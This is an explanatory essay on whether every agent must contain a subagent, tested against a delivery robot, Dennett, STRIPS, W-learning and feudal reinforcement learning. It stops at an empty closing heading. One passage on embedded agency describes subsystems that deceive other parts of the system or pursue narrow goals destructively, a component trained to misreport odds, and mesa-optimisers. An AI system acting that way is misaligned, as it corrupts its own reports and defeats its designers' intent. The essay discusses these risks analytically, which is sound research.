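# Must an agent contain another agent? Subgoals, plan selection and the regress of subagents

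## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

In philosophy and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts to bring about a goal across a range of circumstances. People are the standard case, and many writers add animals, companies and some computer programs. An agent usually reaches its goal through subgoals, which are intermediate states it aims at because they help with something further, and more than one route is usually open. Something inside the agent has to settle which route it takes. If that something is itself an agent, it seems to need a smaller agent inside it to make its choices, and the smaller one needs another. Philosophers call such a chain a regress. The question is whether this regress follows from what it is to be an agent.

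A plan is a sequence of actions or subgoals intended to reach a goal. For example, a delivery robot in the lobby of an office building with a parcel for the fifth floor could take the lift, climb the stairs, or ask a porter to carry the parcel up. It scores each of these three plans as 100 times the probability of success, minus the number of minutes the plan takes.

| Plan | Probability of success | Minutes | Score |
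|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.90 | 4 | 86 |
| Stairs | 0.80 | 6 | 74 |
| Porter | 0.95 | 12 | 83 |

The robot is what decision theorists call an expected utility maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. A delivery is worth 100 points, a failure is worth nothing, and each minute subtracts one point. The robot takes the lift, and its subgoals are to reach the lift, call it and ride it. The porter is more reliable, which adds five points, but eight minutes slower, which subtracts eight. If the lift's chance of success fell below 0.87, the robot would choose the porter. If the lift were out of service, it would choose the porter over the stairs, by 83 points to 74.

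### The argument in four premises

A short routine in the robot reads the three scores and returns the plan with the highest score. This routine is the robot's selector, which is whatever in a system determines which of several competing plans the system carries out. The argument for a regress is about what kind of thing a selector must be.

1. A goal-directed system with subgoals faces competing plans.
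2. Some proper part of the system selects among them.
3. Whatever selects among plans is an agent.
4. Every agent is itself a goal-directed system with subgoals.

The robot has subgoals, so by premise 1 it faces competing plans, and by premise 2 some proper part of it (a part smaller than the whole) selects among them. By premise 3 that part is an agent, and by premise 4 it has subgoals of its own. Premise 1 then applies to that part too, so it faces competing plans, a smaller part of it selects among those, the smaller part is an agent, and so on without end. Each agent in the series is a proper part of the one before, so no agent appears twice. The robot would therefore need infinitely many parts, but it has finitely many. If the reasoning is valid, at least one of the premises is false of the robot.

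The chain continues only because of premise 4. Without it, the other three premises still imply that the robot contains an agent, its selector, but not that the selector has subgoals. The selector might have a single goal and reach it in one step, with no plans to compare, and the chain would stop there. One agent inside another is no stranger than a company with employees, but the claim that every agent must contain another is strange.

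This form of the argument is a reconstruction from different sources. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described the habit of mind behind premise 3. A theorist who calls some event in the brain a signal or a command takes out what Dennett called a loan of intelligence, because a signal is useless without something to read it. Unless the theorist later explains the reader in simpler terms, the theory has a little man hidden in it and has only postponed explaining intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, raise a related worry in computer science. They want the parts of a house-building system to take the whole house into account, but without putting a second house-building system inside the first.

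### Two ways to define an agent

Premises 3 and 4 both use the word "agent", which can be defined by what a system does or by how it is built.

The behavioural way owes most to Dennett, whose example was a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and trace the machine's electrical state through to its output, or take the design stance and work through the program, assuming that it runs as designed. Neither was practical with the best chess computers of the day, even for their designers. The player could instead succeed by taking the intentional stance, which means crediting the machine with information about the board and a set of weighted goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and then asking what the most rational move would be. Dennett thought it a small step from there to calling the machine's information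 its beliefs and its goals and subgoals its desires.

We can treat the delivery robot the same way. A receptionist who has never seen its code but has watched it trade speed against reliability for a few weeks can guess that it will go to the porter's desk when the lift is broken.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made the stronger claim in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. One objection is that even a lectern would then count as a believer, since we can predict that it will stay put by crediting it with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. Dennett answered that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. A second objection is that agency now depends on who is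 looking. Martians who could compute the path of every particle on Wall Street would have no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett replied that they would still miss something real, because indefinitely many different movements of fingers and vocal cords all count as ordering the same 500 shares, and only the intentional stance picks out what they have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

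*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, keeps the stance optional and allows that the same system may in general be read as an agent in many different ways. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is firmer in its reply to sceptics. A critic may say that talk of beliefs and desires is a useful fiction about merely mechanical devices, but on Dennett's criterion the usefulness of the talk is at least good evidence that the devices really are agents.

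Neither position implies much about what is inside the system. As Dennett himself pointed out, an intentional prediction doesn't assume any particular design, so its success cannot confirm one. The receptionist's predictions would be just as good if the robot looked up its route in a printed table that its makers had worked out in advance. This matters for premise 2, which is a claim about what is inside the system.

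The structural way of defining an agent starts with what is inside the system. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that can model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the option that best advances their goals, and it contrasts this with definitions broad enough to include thermostats. This internal structure is usually called an agent-like architecture. It has a world model (an internal representation from which the system can predict what follows from its actions), a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will reach the goal. The robot has all three. Its world model supplies the 0.90 and the 4 minutes for the lift, its goal sets the 100 points for a delivery and the charge for each minute, and its search covers the three routes.

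*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a mathematical version of these ingredients. Its world model has two parts. One gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. The other, written *T*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*), gives the probability that the world moves from state *z* to state *z*′ when the agent does *a*. The goal is a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each complete course of events. The agent follows a policy that maximizes the expected value of *u*, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything seen and done so far. An observer can use this formalism to describe a system's choices even if no part of the system stores *T* or *u*, whereas a structural definition requires the system to contain these components.

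Thermostats show how much the two definitions can differ. Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, as a degenerate case, and he held that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. Levine also treats agency as a matter of degree, but he offers a test that separates the cases. If the thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner when the room is cold and keeps it running as the room gets colder. It can hold the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. The delivery robot can do a little better, since it changes its plan when the lift breaks.

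Both kinds of definition run into difficulty when researchers try to measure agency. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural measure on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves. If the maze holds no cheese, every path is equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish searching from aimless wandering. Structural methods look for goals in a system's internal states, but like behavioural methods, they have trouble identifying which goal they have found, such as whether the robot's goal is to deliver the parcel or to deliver it within ten minutes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could agree that it reflects how well a model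 fits but still hold that it can be measured objectively, since he thought the success of the fit was an objective matter.

The regress argument can tolerate some vagueness in its terms, provided that "agent" means the same thing throughout, but it is hard to find one meaning that suits both premise 3 and premise 4. Premise 3 is easiest to accept in a loose behavioural sense, because one can predict the robot's selector by saying that it prefers high scores. But in that sense a thermostat is also an agent, and it has no subgoals, so premise 4 is false. Premise 4 is more plausible in the structural sense, since a system that searches has alternatives to compare, although it might compare single actions and have no subgoals. Premise 3 is then hard to accept, because a routine that returns the largest of three numbers has no model of lifts or porters. One could try to close the gap by showing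 that agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture, which Scott Garrabrant has conjectured.

### Components and subagents

The robot's battery, wheels, map and selector are all components, and calling something a component does not imply that it is an agent. A subagent is a proper part of an agent and is itself an agent. So premise 2 is only the claim that the robot has a component with a certain job, and the argument needs premise 3 to conclude that this component is a subagent.

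Software engineers use "subagent" differently. In the system described in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), a program built around a language model splits a large task into pieces and starts other programs to handle them. Each of these subagents has the same tools and planning ability as its parent and can start subagents of its own if its piece is complex, so agents can be nested several levels deep. But a subagent can finish a simple piece without starting another, whereas according to the regress argument every agent needs a subagent.

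"Subagent" also has a mathematical sense. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it means one part of an agent's preferences, such as the desire to eat or to sleep, and a theorem shows that a given agent can be factored into any number of distinct subagents. The theorem is about ways of splitting up a probability distribution, much as 12 can be written as many different sums, so it does not imply that a machine contains that many separate mechanisms.

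### Why the question matters for embedded agency

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that asks what an agent is and how one could reason well. Much of it concerns what Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it acts on. They illustrate it with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside, seeing it only through the screen. He can treat himself as indivisible, because nothing in the game can alter him and he never has to think about how he works. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. Standard theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei, but robots and people are in Emmy's position.

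The question of what an agent contains never comes up for Alexei, but it is hard to avoid for Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant hold that there is no atomic act of thinking, so intelligence has to be built out of parts that are not intelligent. They worry that some of the parts may turn out to be agents with goals of their own. An agent that wants to save the world may decide that it needs money and create a subagent that cares only about money. The subagent might then propose plans that look like ordinary money-making but would wreck the world for the sake of more money. They also sketch a deliberately crude design in which one subsystem aims at accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track its own performance. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find it easier to fool the first than to perform well.

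The delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a separate component estimates the odds for the stairs, and its makers trained it by rewarding it whenever the robot took the stairs. If it reports 0.95 instead of 0.80, the stairs score 89 and beat the lift. The robot then takes a worse route even though the selector has worked correctly.

An obvious precaution is to build agents whose parts are not agents. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this will always succeed, because a powerful enough search for good components may find mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that are themselves optimisers. The regress argument, if it were sound, would make the precaution impossible whatever a search might find, because every agent would have to contain another.

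## Is whatever chooses between plans an agent?

There is a good case for premise 3, that whatever selects among plans is an agent. The philosopher Pollock argued in *Planning Agents* that a rational agent must be able to select and perform actions, and that it adopts a plan by comparing the plan's expected value with that of its competitors. The delivery robot's selector makes this comparison. Its standard of success is to return the plan with the highest score, and it responds to reasons. If the lift breaks down and the lift plan's chance of success drops to 0.10, that plan's score falls to 6 and the selector switches to the porter. The wheels and the battery do nothing comparable. If choosing for reasons makes the robot an agent, the part that does the choosing seems to have the best claim to be one too.

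But a part need not share the abilities of the whole. A clock tells the time and none of its gears does. Choosing for reasons might likewise take several parts, none of which chooses for reasons by itself, so it helps to look at how little a selector can be. For three plans it can be as short as this:

```
best = lift
for plan in (stairs, porter):
    if score[plan] > score[best]:
        best = plan
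return best
```

On a normal day, the loop starts with the lift, which scores 86, and returns it because the stairs (74) and the porter (83) score lower. When the lift scores 6, the stairs replace it, the porter then replaces the stairs, and the loop returns the porter.

### Four tests of the loop

The loop passes Dennett's test, the intentional stance, in the way a thermostat does. Crediting it with accurate information about the scores and a desire for high ones always predicts its output correctly. But the stance adds hardly any predictive power here, just as it added none for the lectern, because anyone who can read five lines of code can predict the loop just as well from its design. The stance is more useful to the receptionist who watches the robot, but she credits the robot with beliefs about lifts and porters, and nothing in the loop corresponds to those beliefs.

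The loop doesn't meet the structural definition, which requires a world model, a goal and a search. It searches, although only over three items, but it has no world model. It would run the same way if the three scores were replaced with ratings of three restaurants. Its standard, that a higher number is better, is also not the robot's goal of delivering parcels. The loop comes closer to meeting a looser definition, which Demski's *Selection vs Control* quotes from an essay on mesa-optimisers. That definition counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. The stored scores could perhaps count as such an objective, but the definition is of an optimiser rather than an agent, and it doesn't require a world model.

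A defender of premise 3 could say that the selector includes more than the loop: it also includes the scoring routine and the estimates it uses. This larger selector has a world model, a goal and a search, so it counts as an agent. But premise 2 then applies to it too, and the part of it that selects is the loop, which is not an agent. Redrawing the boundary therefore adds only one agent to the robot before the regress ends.

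Demski's own concern is a distinction between two kinds of optimisation, selection and control. A program that tries out many settings for a neural network and keeps the best is a selection process. It can try any option, it gets direct feedback on each, trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. The targeting system of a heat-seeking missile is a control process. It follows exactly one path, it can't go back, and each decision affects which decisions are open to it later. The delivery robot is a controller too, because it can't recover the minutes it spends walking to a broken lift. The loop is about as pure a case of selection as there could be, because it checks every option and outputs the maximum directly. Demski describes this as an extreme that is possible when evaluation takes so little computation that a process can check everything.

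Demski asks when a controller becomes an agent by considering bottle caps, thermostats, plants, guided missiles and chess programs. A chess program is a controller because every move matters to the game, but it picks each move by evaluating many candidates separately. He finds a controller with a search inside it clearly agent-like, and suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before that stage. In the robot's case, this makes the controller the agent and the loop only the search inside it. The controller and the loop can succeed or fail separately. For example, if the lift has broken down and nobody has updated its score, the loop still works correctly when it returns the plan with 86 points, but the robot is left waiting for a lift that doesn't work.

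The loop is therefore a selection process, but not the kind of controller that Demski would call an agent. This conclusion isn't completely certain, because he ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. One could analyse the loop as a controller that has one chance to return a good plan. It would be a very limited controller, because its only inputs are three numbers and it has nothing to control.

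*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The paper's simplest example of an agent is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. Heading left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned of the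 change over repeated trials will head left.

Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. The experimenter changes how one part of the world works and checks whether the rule governing another variable, such as the mouse's direction, changes in response. The experimenter then cuts that variable off from its effects and checks again. If the response disappears, the variable was responding because of what it could bring about, and the procedure labels it a decision.

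To apply this test to the loop, suppose an engineer crosses two wires, so that the output "lift" sends the robot to the stairs and the output "stairs" sends it to the lift. Given the same scores, the loop still returns "lift". It did return something different when the lift broke, but only because its input had changed. Its policy, the rule that takes it from scores to a plan, stayed the same, so the loop fails the test.

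The robot may pass. If it updates its estimates after each trip, it will find that the output "lift" now takes six minutes and works 80% of the time. The two outputs' scores will swap, the loop will return "stairs", and the robot will ride the lift again. If its makers fixed the estimates at the factory, the robot fails as well. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat when someone changes the heater so that it cools, and of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) once the training has stopped. They would count such a device as an agent only together with the process that created it, because designers who knew of the change would have built it differently.

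One of their examples seems to support premise 3. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each available action and an actor uses those estimates to choose one. The actor does almost exactly what the loop does. Yet the procedure identifies two agents here, an actor whose goal is a high rating from the critic, and a critic whose goal is to make its ratings match the real reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that an analyst who modelled the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward.

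Kenton and colleagues count the actor as an agent because they model it as something that adapts. If low ratings came to mean good actions, the actor in their model would start choosing the action with the lowest rating. An actor that is still learning might do this, whereas the five-line loop would go on returning the highest number. The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. If it contains only the action, the state that follows and the reward, there is a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate. So even on a reading that favours the claim that whatever chooses between plans is an agent, that agent is present at one level of description and absent at another.

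### When there are too many plans to list

The loop looks trivial partly because it is given three plans that already have scores, while a real planner has to find its plans. If a robot has ten options at each of twelve steps, there are a trillion possible plans, and scoring them all at a million plans a second would take more than eleven days. Something has to decide which plans are worth scoring, and that seems to take judgement. This is the best reply to the four tests that a defender of premise 3 has.

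Pollock shows that the difficulty lies in exceptions and side effects as well as in numbers. He can usually feed his cat by opening a can, emptying it into a bowl and putting the bowl in front of the cat. This will not work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or has been frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. The side effects are endless too, and which of them matter depends on the problem. A meal makes the cat slightly heavier, which is irrelevant unless he is balancing on a board that will collapse under the extra weight.

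Almost all the AI planners that Pollock discusses avoid this problem by having a person write down the relevant conditions and effects of each action beforehand. He objects that the person generally has to solve the planning problem first to know what to write down, which makes the planner unnecessary. A planner without this help must reason about the world while it plans, and revise the plan as it answers the questions that planning raises.

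Demski's account of search supports the same reply. A good search algorithm chooses which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses processing time that it cannot recover, so the selection process contains a control process. Some algorithms model where in the search space the good options are likely to be. When evaluations take long enough, it can be worth running another search to plan which options to test. A selector like this has a model, a goal (to find a good plan quickly) and a search of its own. It therefore passes the structural test, and it arguably passes the causal one because it changes course in response to what it finds.

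This shows that some selectors are agents. But Premise 3 covers all selectors, and the regress needs it to hold at every level, since one selector that is not an agent is enough to end the chain. A selector can also decide where to look without much judgement. Suppose the robot considers its plans in order of speed and takes the first that scores above 80. It scores the lift, gets 86 and stops without scoring the stairs or the porter. When the lift is broken, it scores the stairs at 74, moves on to the porter at 83 and takes that plan. This rule settles what to examine and when to stop, but it is hardly more of an agent than the loop.

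Pollock could object that such a rule will work only in buildings like those its makers had in mind. That seems right, but then the makers supplied the judgement behind the rule, and they are not parts of the robot. More complex selectors also tend to rely on simple rules in the end. Demski notes that algorithms that model the search space usually avoid searching through the model, so in most cases the nesting stops after a step or two.

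Pollock's argument also challenges premise 2, that some proper part of the system does the selecting. He holds that reasoning about the world, planning, and carrying out the plan must all be interleaved, because each affects the course of the others. If so, a sophisticated planner may have no separate part that judges plans while other parts supply information and carry out its decisions. Its reasoning system is still only part of the robot, since it excludes the wheels and the battery, and one could call it an agent inside the robot, as one might call a brain an agent inside a body. But it is hard to find another agent inside the reasoning system, because if judgement depends on all of that reasoning working together, no smaller part has enough knowledge to judge the plans.

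### Selection without a central selector

Perhaps selection does not need a selector. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, designed a way for modules inside a robot to settle among themselves which of them controls it. Each module has its own goal, such as finding food or avoiding predators, and proposes an action at every step, but the robot can carry out only one. In earlier robots built on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's design, the programmer decided how to resolve such conflicts. Humphrys wanted the modules to resolve them using only local information, without a global controller that analyses every module. He calls the modules agents because each could run the robot on its own, but he concedes in a footnote that on a stricter definition the robot might be the only agent.

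Every module *i* learns a table of values *Qᵢ*(*x*, *a*). Each value estimates the total reward that the module will get if the robot does *a* in state *x* and acts in the module's interest from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The module also keeps a weight *Wᵢ*(*x*) for each state. One step of the method goes like this:

1. The robot observes the state *x*.
2. Each module *i* proposes an action *aᵢ*, usually the one with the highest *Q* value, and attaches its weight *Wᵢ*(*x*).
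3. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest weight. Call the module that made it *k*.
4. The world moves to a new state *y*, and each module receives a reward *rᵢ* according to its own goal.
5. All the modules use the outcome to improve their *Q* values, and every module except *k* updates its weight.

The rule for updating the weight is:

*Wᵢ*(*x*) := (1 − α) *Wᵢ*(*x*) + α [ *Qᵢ*(*x*, *aᵢ*) − ( *rᵢ* + γ *Vᵢ*(*y*) ) ]

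Here *Vᵢ*(*y*) is the module's highest *Q* value for any action in *y*, γ discounts future rewards and is at least 0 and less than 1, and α is the learning rate. *Qᵢ*(*x*, *aᵢ*) is the total discounted reward the module predicted if the robot followed its proposal. The expression in round brackets is the reward the module received when the robot followed another module's proposal, plus the discounted value it predicts from the new state. The module's loss is the difference between the two. When α takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in turn, the weight is the module's average loss so far.

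*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) gives an example with two modules and two actions. The numbers are the *Q* values.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Module A | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Module B | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose both weights start at zero and the robot happens to follow A, which proposes action 1. B predicted 0.9 and gets nothing, so its weight rises to 0.9 and the robot switches to B's choice, action 2. A predicted 1.1 and gets 1.0, so its weight rises only to 0.1. That is still below B's weight, so the robot settles on action 2. If the robot had followed the module with the highest *Q* value, it would have chosen A, by 1.1 to 0.9, and the two modules would have received a total of 1.1 instead of 1.9.

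The leader's weight has to stay fixed. Its expected loss is zero while the robot follows it, so updating its weight would lower the weight until another module overtook it, and the lead would keep changing forever. Humphrys sketches a proof that, with the leader's weight fixed, the contest in each state ends. A module can take the lead only with a higher weight than the current leader's, so, apart from chance fluctuations, the leading weight rises with each change of leader. It cannot rise forever, because there are only finitely many possible losses that one module can cause another.

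Which module wins can depend on which one the robot follows first. Suppose there are three modules. Module 1 loses 3 points when the robot follows module 2, module 2 loses 9 points when it follows module 3, and there are no other losses. If the robot starts with module 2, module 1 takes over with a weight of 3 and stays in control. If it starts with module 3, module 2 takes over with a weight of 9 and stays in control. A central selector that compared all the losses could choose the same winner every time, but this system doesn't have one.

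W-learning chooses one action at a time rather than a whole plan, although the result can look like a plan. In one illustration, a robot has a food module and a hiding module. The hiding module always proposes going to the nest, with a weight of 9. The food module outweighs it with a weight of 10 when the robot is carrying no food, but has a weight of only 5 when the robot is carrying some. The robot goes out, picks up food and takes it home, although no part of it stores this two-step plan.

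Humphrys tested the method on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge. In one version, a central switch learned which module to follow in each full state of the house, and the robot scored 13.641 points per 100 steps. Under W-learning, the switch was a simple gate that let through the proposal with the highest weight. The robot scored 13.446, and the number of stored values fell from 9.6 million to 1,600. A hand-written program with strict priorities scored 8.612. The best score, 18.212, came from a variant in which the modules calculate their losses directly from their *Q* values in a few rounds before each step.

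So a selector with extensive knowledge of its surroundings did only slightly better than one with none, at least in this small artificial world. The comparison is imperfect because the W-learning robot had eight modules instead of five, and Humphrys set the size of their rewards with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm improved the settings over many generations, guided by the overall score, so some of the judgement came from outside the robot, as it did with the rule that stops at 80 points.

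A defender of premise 2 will correctly say that the gate is itself a selector, since it settles which proposal the robot carries out. The gate is the five-line loop with weights in place of scores. Humphrys himself writes that "Action Selection must take place somewhere" in *The general form of a Society of Mind based on Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis.

W-learning therefore does not refute premise 2, but it shows how little the premise may require. A designer could even remove the separate gate and let each module's signal suppress the others in proportion to its weight until only the strongest is left. The outcome would be decided as in a tug-of-war, where the rope moves towards the stronger side without a third party choosing. Premise 2 is still true if the modules' interaction counts as a part of the robot, but it is harder to believe that this interaction is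 an agent than that a separate selector is one.

The modules are more plausibly agents than the gate is. Each has its own goal and, while it is still learning, adapts if its actions start to have different effects. A W-learning robot may therefore contain several subagents, but the gate that chooses between them is not one of them. The regress also ends quickly inside a module, which finds its preferred action by comparing *Q* values, and a loop can do that too.

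Humphrys did find that such a robot can get stuck in an endless chain, in an extension of the method that lets a module propose doing whatever another module would do. Two modules may each learn at the same time that the other's action suits it better. If either of them then wins, each calls the other and the robot never acts. A designer can remove this loop, and Humphrys suggests adding some randomness to the proposals or arranging the modules so that a chain of calls cannot return to its start. The loop runs between two modules, whereas the regress argument requires a chain that descends through ever smaller agents.

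### The sense of "agent" that makes premise 3 true

Premise 3 is true in the loose behavioural sense of "agent", which covers both the loop and the gate. But premise 4, that every agent has subgoals, is false of them, as it was of the thermostat. The loop makes two comparisons and returns an answer. It doesn't aim at any intermediate state and has no alternative ways of making the comparisons, so a selector inside it would have nothing to select.

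The causal definition doesn't save the argument, because it allows agents without subgoals. The actor in the actor-critic model is an agent on that definition and does roughly what the loop does. The mouse has a subgoal because it must reach the right square to get the cheese, but the actor has none, since its choice of action fixes its rating directly. Premise 4 is therefore still false. We could raise the standard until every agent does have subgoals, as a search algorithm that plans its own tests does. But then the loop would no longer count as an agent, although it would still select among the robot's plans, so premise 3 would be false.

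## Does a subgoal need an agent of its own to pursue it?

According to Premise 4, every agent has subgoals. Whether each subgoal needs something inside the agent to pursue it, and whether that something must be a smaller agent, depends on what a subgoal is in a working system. It can be an entry in a data structure, like an item on a shopping list, which does nothing until something reads it. It can also be a process that steers towards a state, like a shopper sent out for milk. Engineers could build the delivery robot with either kind of subgoal.

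### Subgoals as entries in a stack

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for robots that move between places and push objects around. The planner describes the world as a list of statements. It describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it), the statements it makes true and the statements it makes false. To reach a goal, the planner finds an action that would make the goal true and then treats that action's preconditions as new goals. The delivery robot needs three actions to take its parcel up in the lift:

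| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the lift | Robot at entrance | Robot at lift | Robot at entrance |
| Call the lift | Robot at lift | Lift open | Nothing |
| Ride the lift | Lift open | Parcel on fifth floor | Lift open, robot at lift |

Dyer's *Planning* gives a teaching version of STRIPS that keeps its goals in a stack, a list that changes only at the top. The procedure removes the top item. If the item is a goal that is already true, the procedure moves on. If the goal is false, the procedure picks an action that would make it true and puts that action on the stack, with the action's preconditions on top. If the item is an action, the procedure updates its description of the world as if the robot had carried it out.

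| Step | What the procedure does | Stack afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts with the delivery | *Goal:* parcel on fifth floor |
| 1 | Finds the goal false, picks an action | *Goal:* lift open / Ride the lift |
| 2 | Finds the goal false, picks an action | *Goal:* robot at lift / Call the lift / Ride the lift |
| 3 | Finds the goal false, picks an action | *Goal:* robot at entrance / Drive to the lift / Call the lift / Ride the lift |
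| 4 | Finds the goal true | Drive to the lift / Call the lift / Ride the lift |
| 5 | Applies the drive | Call the lift / Ride the lift |
| 6 | Applies the call | Ride the lift |
| 7 | Applies the ride | Empty |

The robot stays still during planning. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an action in the planner, which only changes the description of the world, from the routine that moves the machine. The plan is the three actions in the order they left the stack, and the robot then runs a routine for each. At step 1 the procedure could also have picked the stairs or the porter, and the robot's selector makes that choice.

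One fixed procedure dealt with all four goals. "Robot at lift" was a line in the robot's memory for one step, and only the procedure worked on it. Lecture notes from UT Austin describe the planner as solving each precondition recursively, running itself again on the new goal. The second run isn't a smaller agent, because it uses the same code and the same description of the world. The runs end when they reach a goal that is already true, such as "robot at entrance". They might never end if a goal led back to itself, so a planner needs a way to detect loops, as Nilsson and Fikes assume theirs does in their worked example.

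The original STRIPS keeps several alternatives open in a search tree, rather than using a single stack. Each node pairs a world model with a list of goals, which are two of the three ingredients of an agent-like architecture. The third is search, which a single executive procedure carries out by choosing a node and working on the first goal in its list.

Subgoals can fit together well under this arrangement. In Nilsson and Fikes's example, a robot has to move object B to a place *k* and get object C away from where it stands. The planner first selects a push that moves C, leaving the destination blank. The robot must be beside B to push it, so the planner then fills in the blank with B's location. Pushing C there also brings the robot to B, which it then pushes to *k*. No separate part of the planner coordinates the two subgoals.

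Subgoals can also conflict, so that achieving one undoes another. Dyer describes three blocks, with C on top of A, and B beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the planner puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it puts B on C first, it has to take B off again to get at A, which is still under C. If a subgoal is only an entry on a list, nothing protects it after the planner crosses it off.

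### Subgoals with a process of their own

Reinforcement learning can give a subgoal a more active form. An ordinary learner chooses one small action at a time, while a hierarchical learner also has larger units to choose from. One common unit is the option, which has three parts:

- an initiation set *I*, containing the states in which the option can start
- a policy π, giving the probability of each action in each state
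- a termination condition β, where β(*s*) is the probability that the option stops when it reaches state *s*

The robot might have an option for crossing the lobby. The option can start anywhere in the lobby, its policy steers the robot around people towards the lift, and β is 1 within half a metre of the lift and 0 elsewhere. If the robot sends ten commands a second to its wheels and the crossing takes 40 seconds, choosing the option once covers 400 commands.

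This definition doesn't mention a goal, and the policy could be a fixed list of turns. But researchers often use a goal to train the policy. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, much of the work on learning options has looked for suitable reward functions to train them with. A trained policy can run without that reward, so the subgoal may have shaped the option without being stored in it.

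Feudal learning, which Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1993, comes closer to giving each subgoal its own pursuer. A manager chooses a target, and a worker chooses the actions that might reach it. The manager rewards the worker for its progress and, as *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) explains, can choose another target once the worker has reached this one. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a simple formula for the worker's reward:

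*r* = −‖*s* + *g* − *s*′‖

Here *s* is the state before the worker's action, *s*′ is the state after it, and *g* is the change the manager specifies. The bars stand for distance, so the reward increases as the worker gets closer to the target *s* + *g*. Suppose the robot is at position (2, 1) in the lobby, measured in metres, and the manager specifies a move of (3, 0), which sets the target at (5, 1). If the worker moves to (3, 1), it is two metres short and its reward is −2. If it moves to (2, 2) instead, its reward is about −3.16. After the move to (3, 1), the system reduces *g* to (2, 0), which keeps the target in the same place. The manager sets a new target after a fixed number of steps.

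This reward depends only on the distance to the target, so the worker loses no reward if it shakes the parcel to pieces on the way. Dayan and Hinton favoured hiding the reward for the whole task from the lower levels. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes this by training the worker on *R* + α*Rᴵ*, where *R* is the reward for the whole task, *Rᴵ* is the reward for following the manager, and α sets the balance between them.

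Suppose the worker can drive straight over a cable or go round it. Driving over it scores −10 for following the manager and loses 4 points on the task because it shakes the parcel. Going round scores −14 for following the manager and loses none on the task. If α is 0.5, the totals are −9 for the cable and −7 for the detour, so the worker goes round. If α is 2, the totals are −24 and −28, so it drives over the cable. A worker that received no task reward would always drive over it.

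The worker is a good candidate for an agent in the behavioural sense. Wherever it starts in the lobby, it heads for the target, and an observer who knows the target can predict its route without studying its inner workings. It can also pass the causal test of Kenton and colleagues as long as it keeps learning. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the manager and its workers as separate agents. In a room with three objects, the manager might have three possible messages, each rewarding a worker for getting close to a different object. Choosing a message is one of the manager's actions.

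The worker fits the structural definition less well. In FeUdal Networks, it multiplies the manager's goal, compressed into a short list of numbers, by a table with a row for each action. This gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "ahead" scores 2 while "left" and "right" score 0, the worker goes ahead with probability 0.79. The worker has a goal, but this calculation doesn't predict what would follow from each action or search through alternatives. The worker also has no control over its goal, and its design gives it no subgoals.

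### Does such a process respect the rest of the plan?

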